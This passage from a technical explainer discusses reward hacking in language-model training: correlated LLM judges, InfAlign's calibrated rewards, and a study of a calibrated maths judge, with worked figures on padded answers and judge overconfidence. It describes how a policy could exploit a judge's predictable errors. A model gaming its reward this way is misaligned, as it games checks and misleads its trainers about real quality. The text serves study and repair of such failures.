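If the fraction is one half, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones, which gives c = 0.44. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones. The developer would gain more by adding a judge that makes different mistakes, perhaps one trained on different data or one that runs the code instead of reading it. Disagreement between judges can reveal individual errors, but not an error they all share.

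### Calibrated rewards

Some repairs change what the reward's numbers mean. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace a response's score with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. They call this a calibrated reward and report that it reduces reward hacking.

In the earlier example, 10% of answers are padded and score 2, while plain ones score 1. Calibration gives a padded answer a reward of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 and a plain answer 0.45. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5, which at β = 3 would lower the padded share after training from 69% to 33%, but padded answers still get the higher reward. The gap would also be 0.5 if padded answers scored 100 or 1.01, so the method limits the effect of very large errors but can amplify tiny ones.

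Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, use calibration in its more common sense, that about 80% of answers with a reward of 0.8 should be correct. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, works without an answer key and estimates the probability that a mathematics answer is correct. They average its results over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect" to remove any preference for the option listed first. They then adjust the probability using a formula with two constants, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

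Training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps with the calibrated reward raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training with the answer key. The same training with random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured calibration on the policy's own answers during training, where a repair matters most. The average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same language model and adjustments but read the probabilities directly from the model's next-token predictions. They saw no sign of reward hacking, although 100 training steps is a short test.

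A judge that is well calibrated on average can still make predictable errors. On problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were. Training on those problems with the judge raised accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with the answer key, a difference that was not statistically significant. Difficulty predicts the judge's overconfidence, but the policy can't choose which problems it gets. The algorithm also compares answers to the same problem, so an equal overestimate for all of them would cancel out. The error would become exploitable if some way of writing a wrong answer received a larger overestimate than the others.
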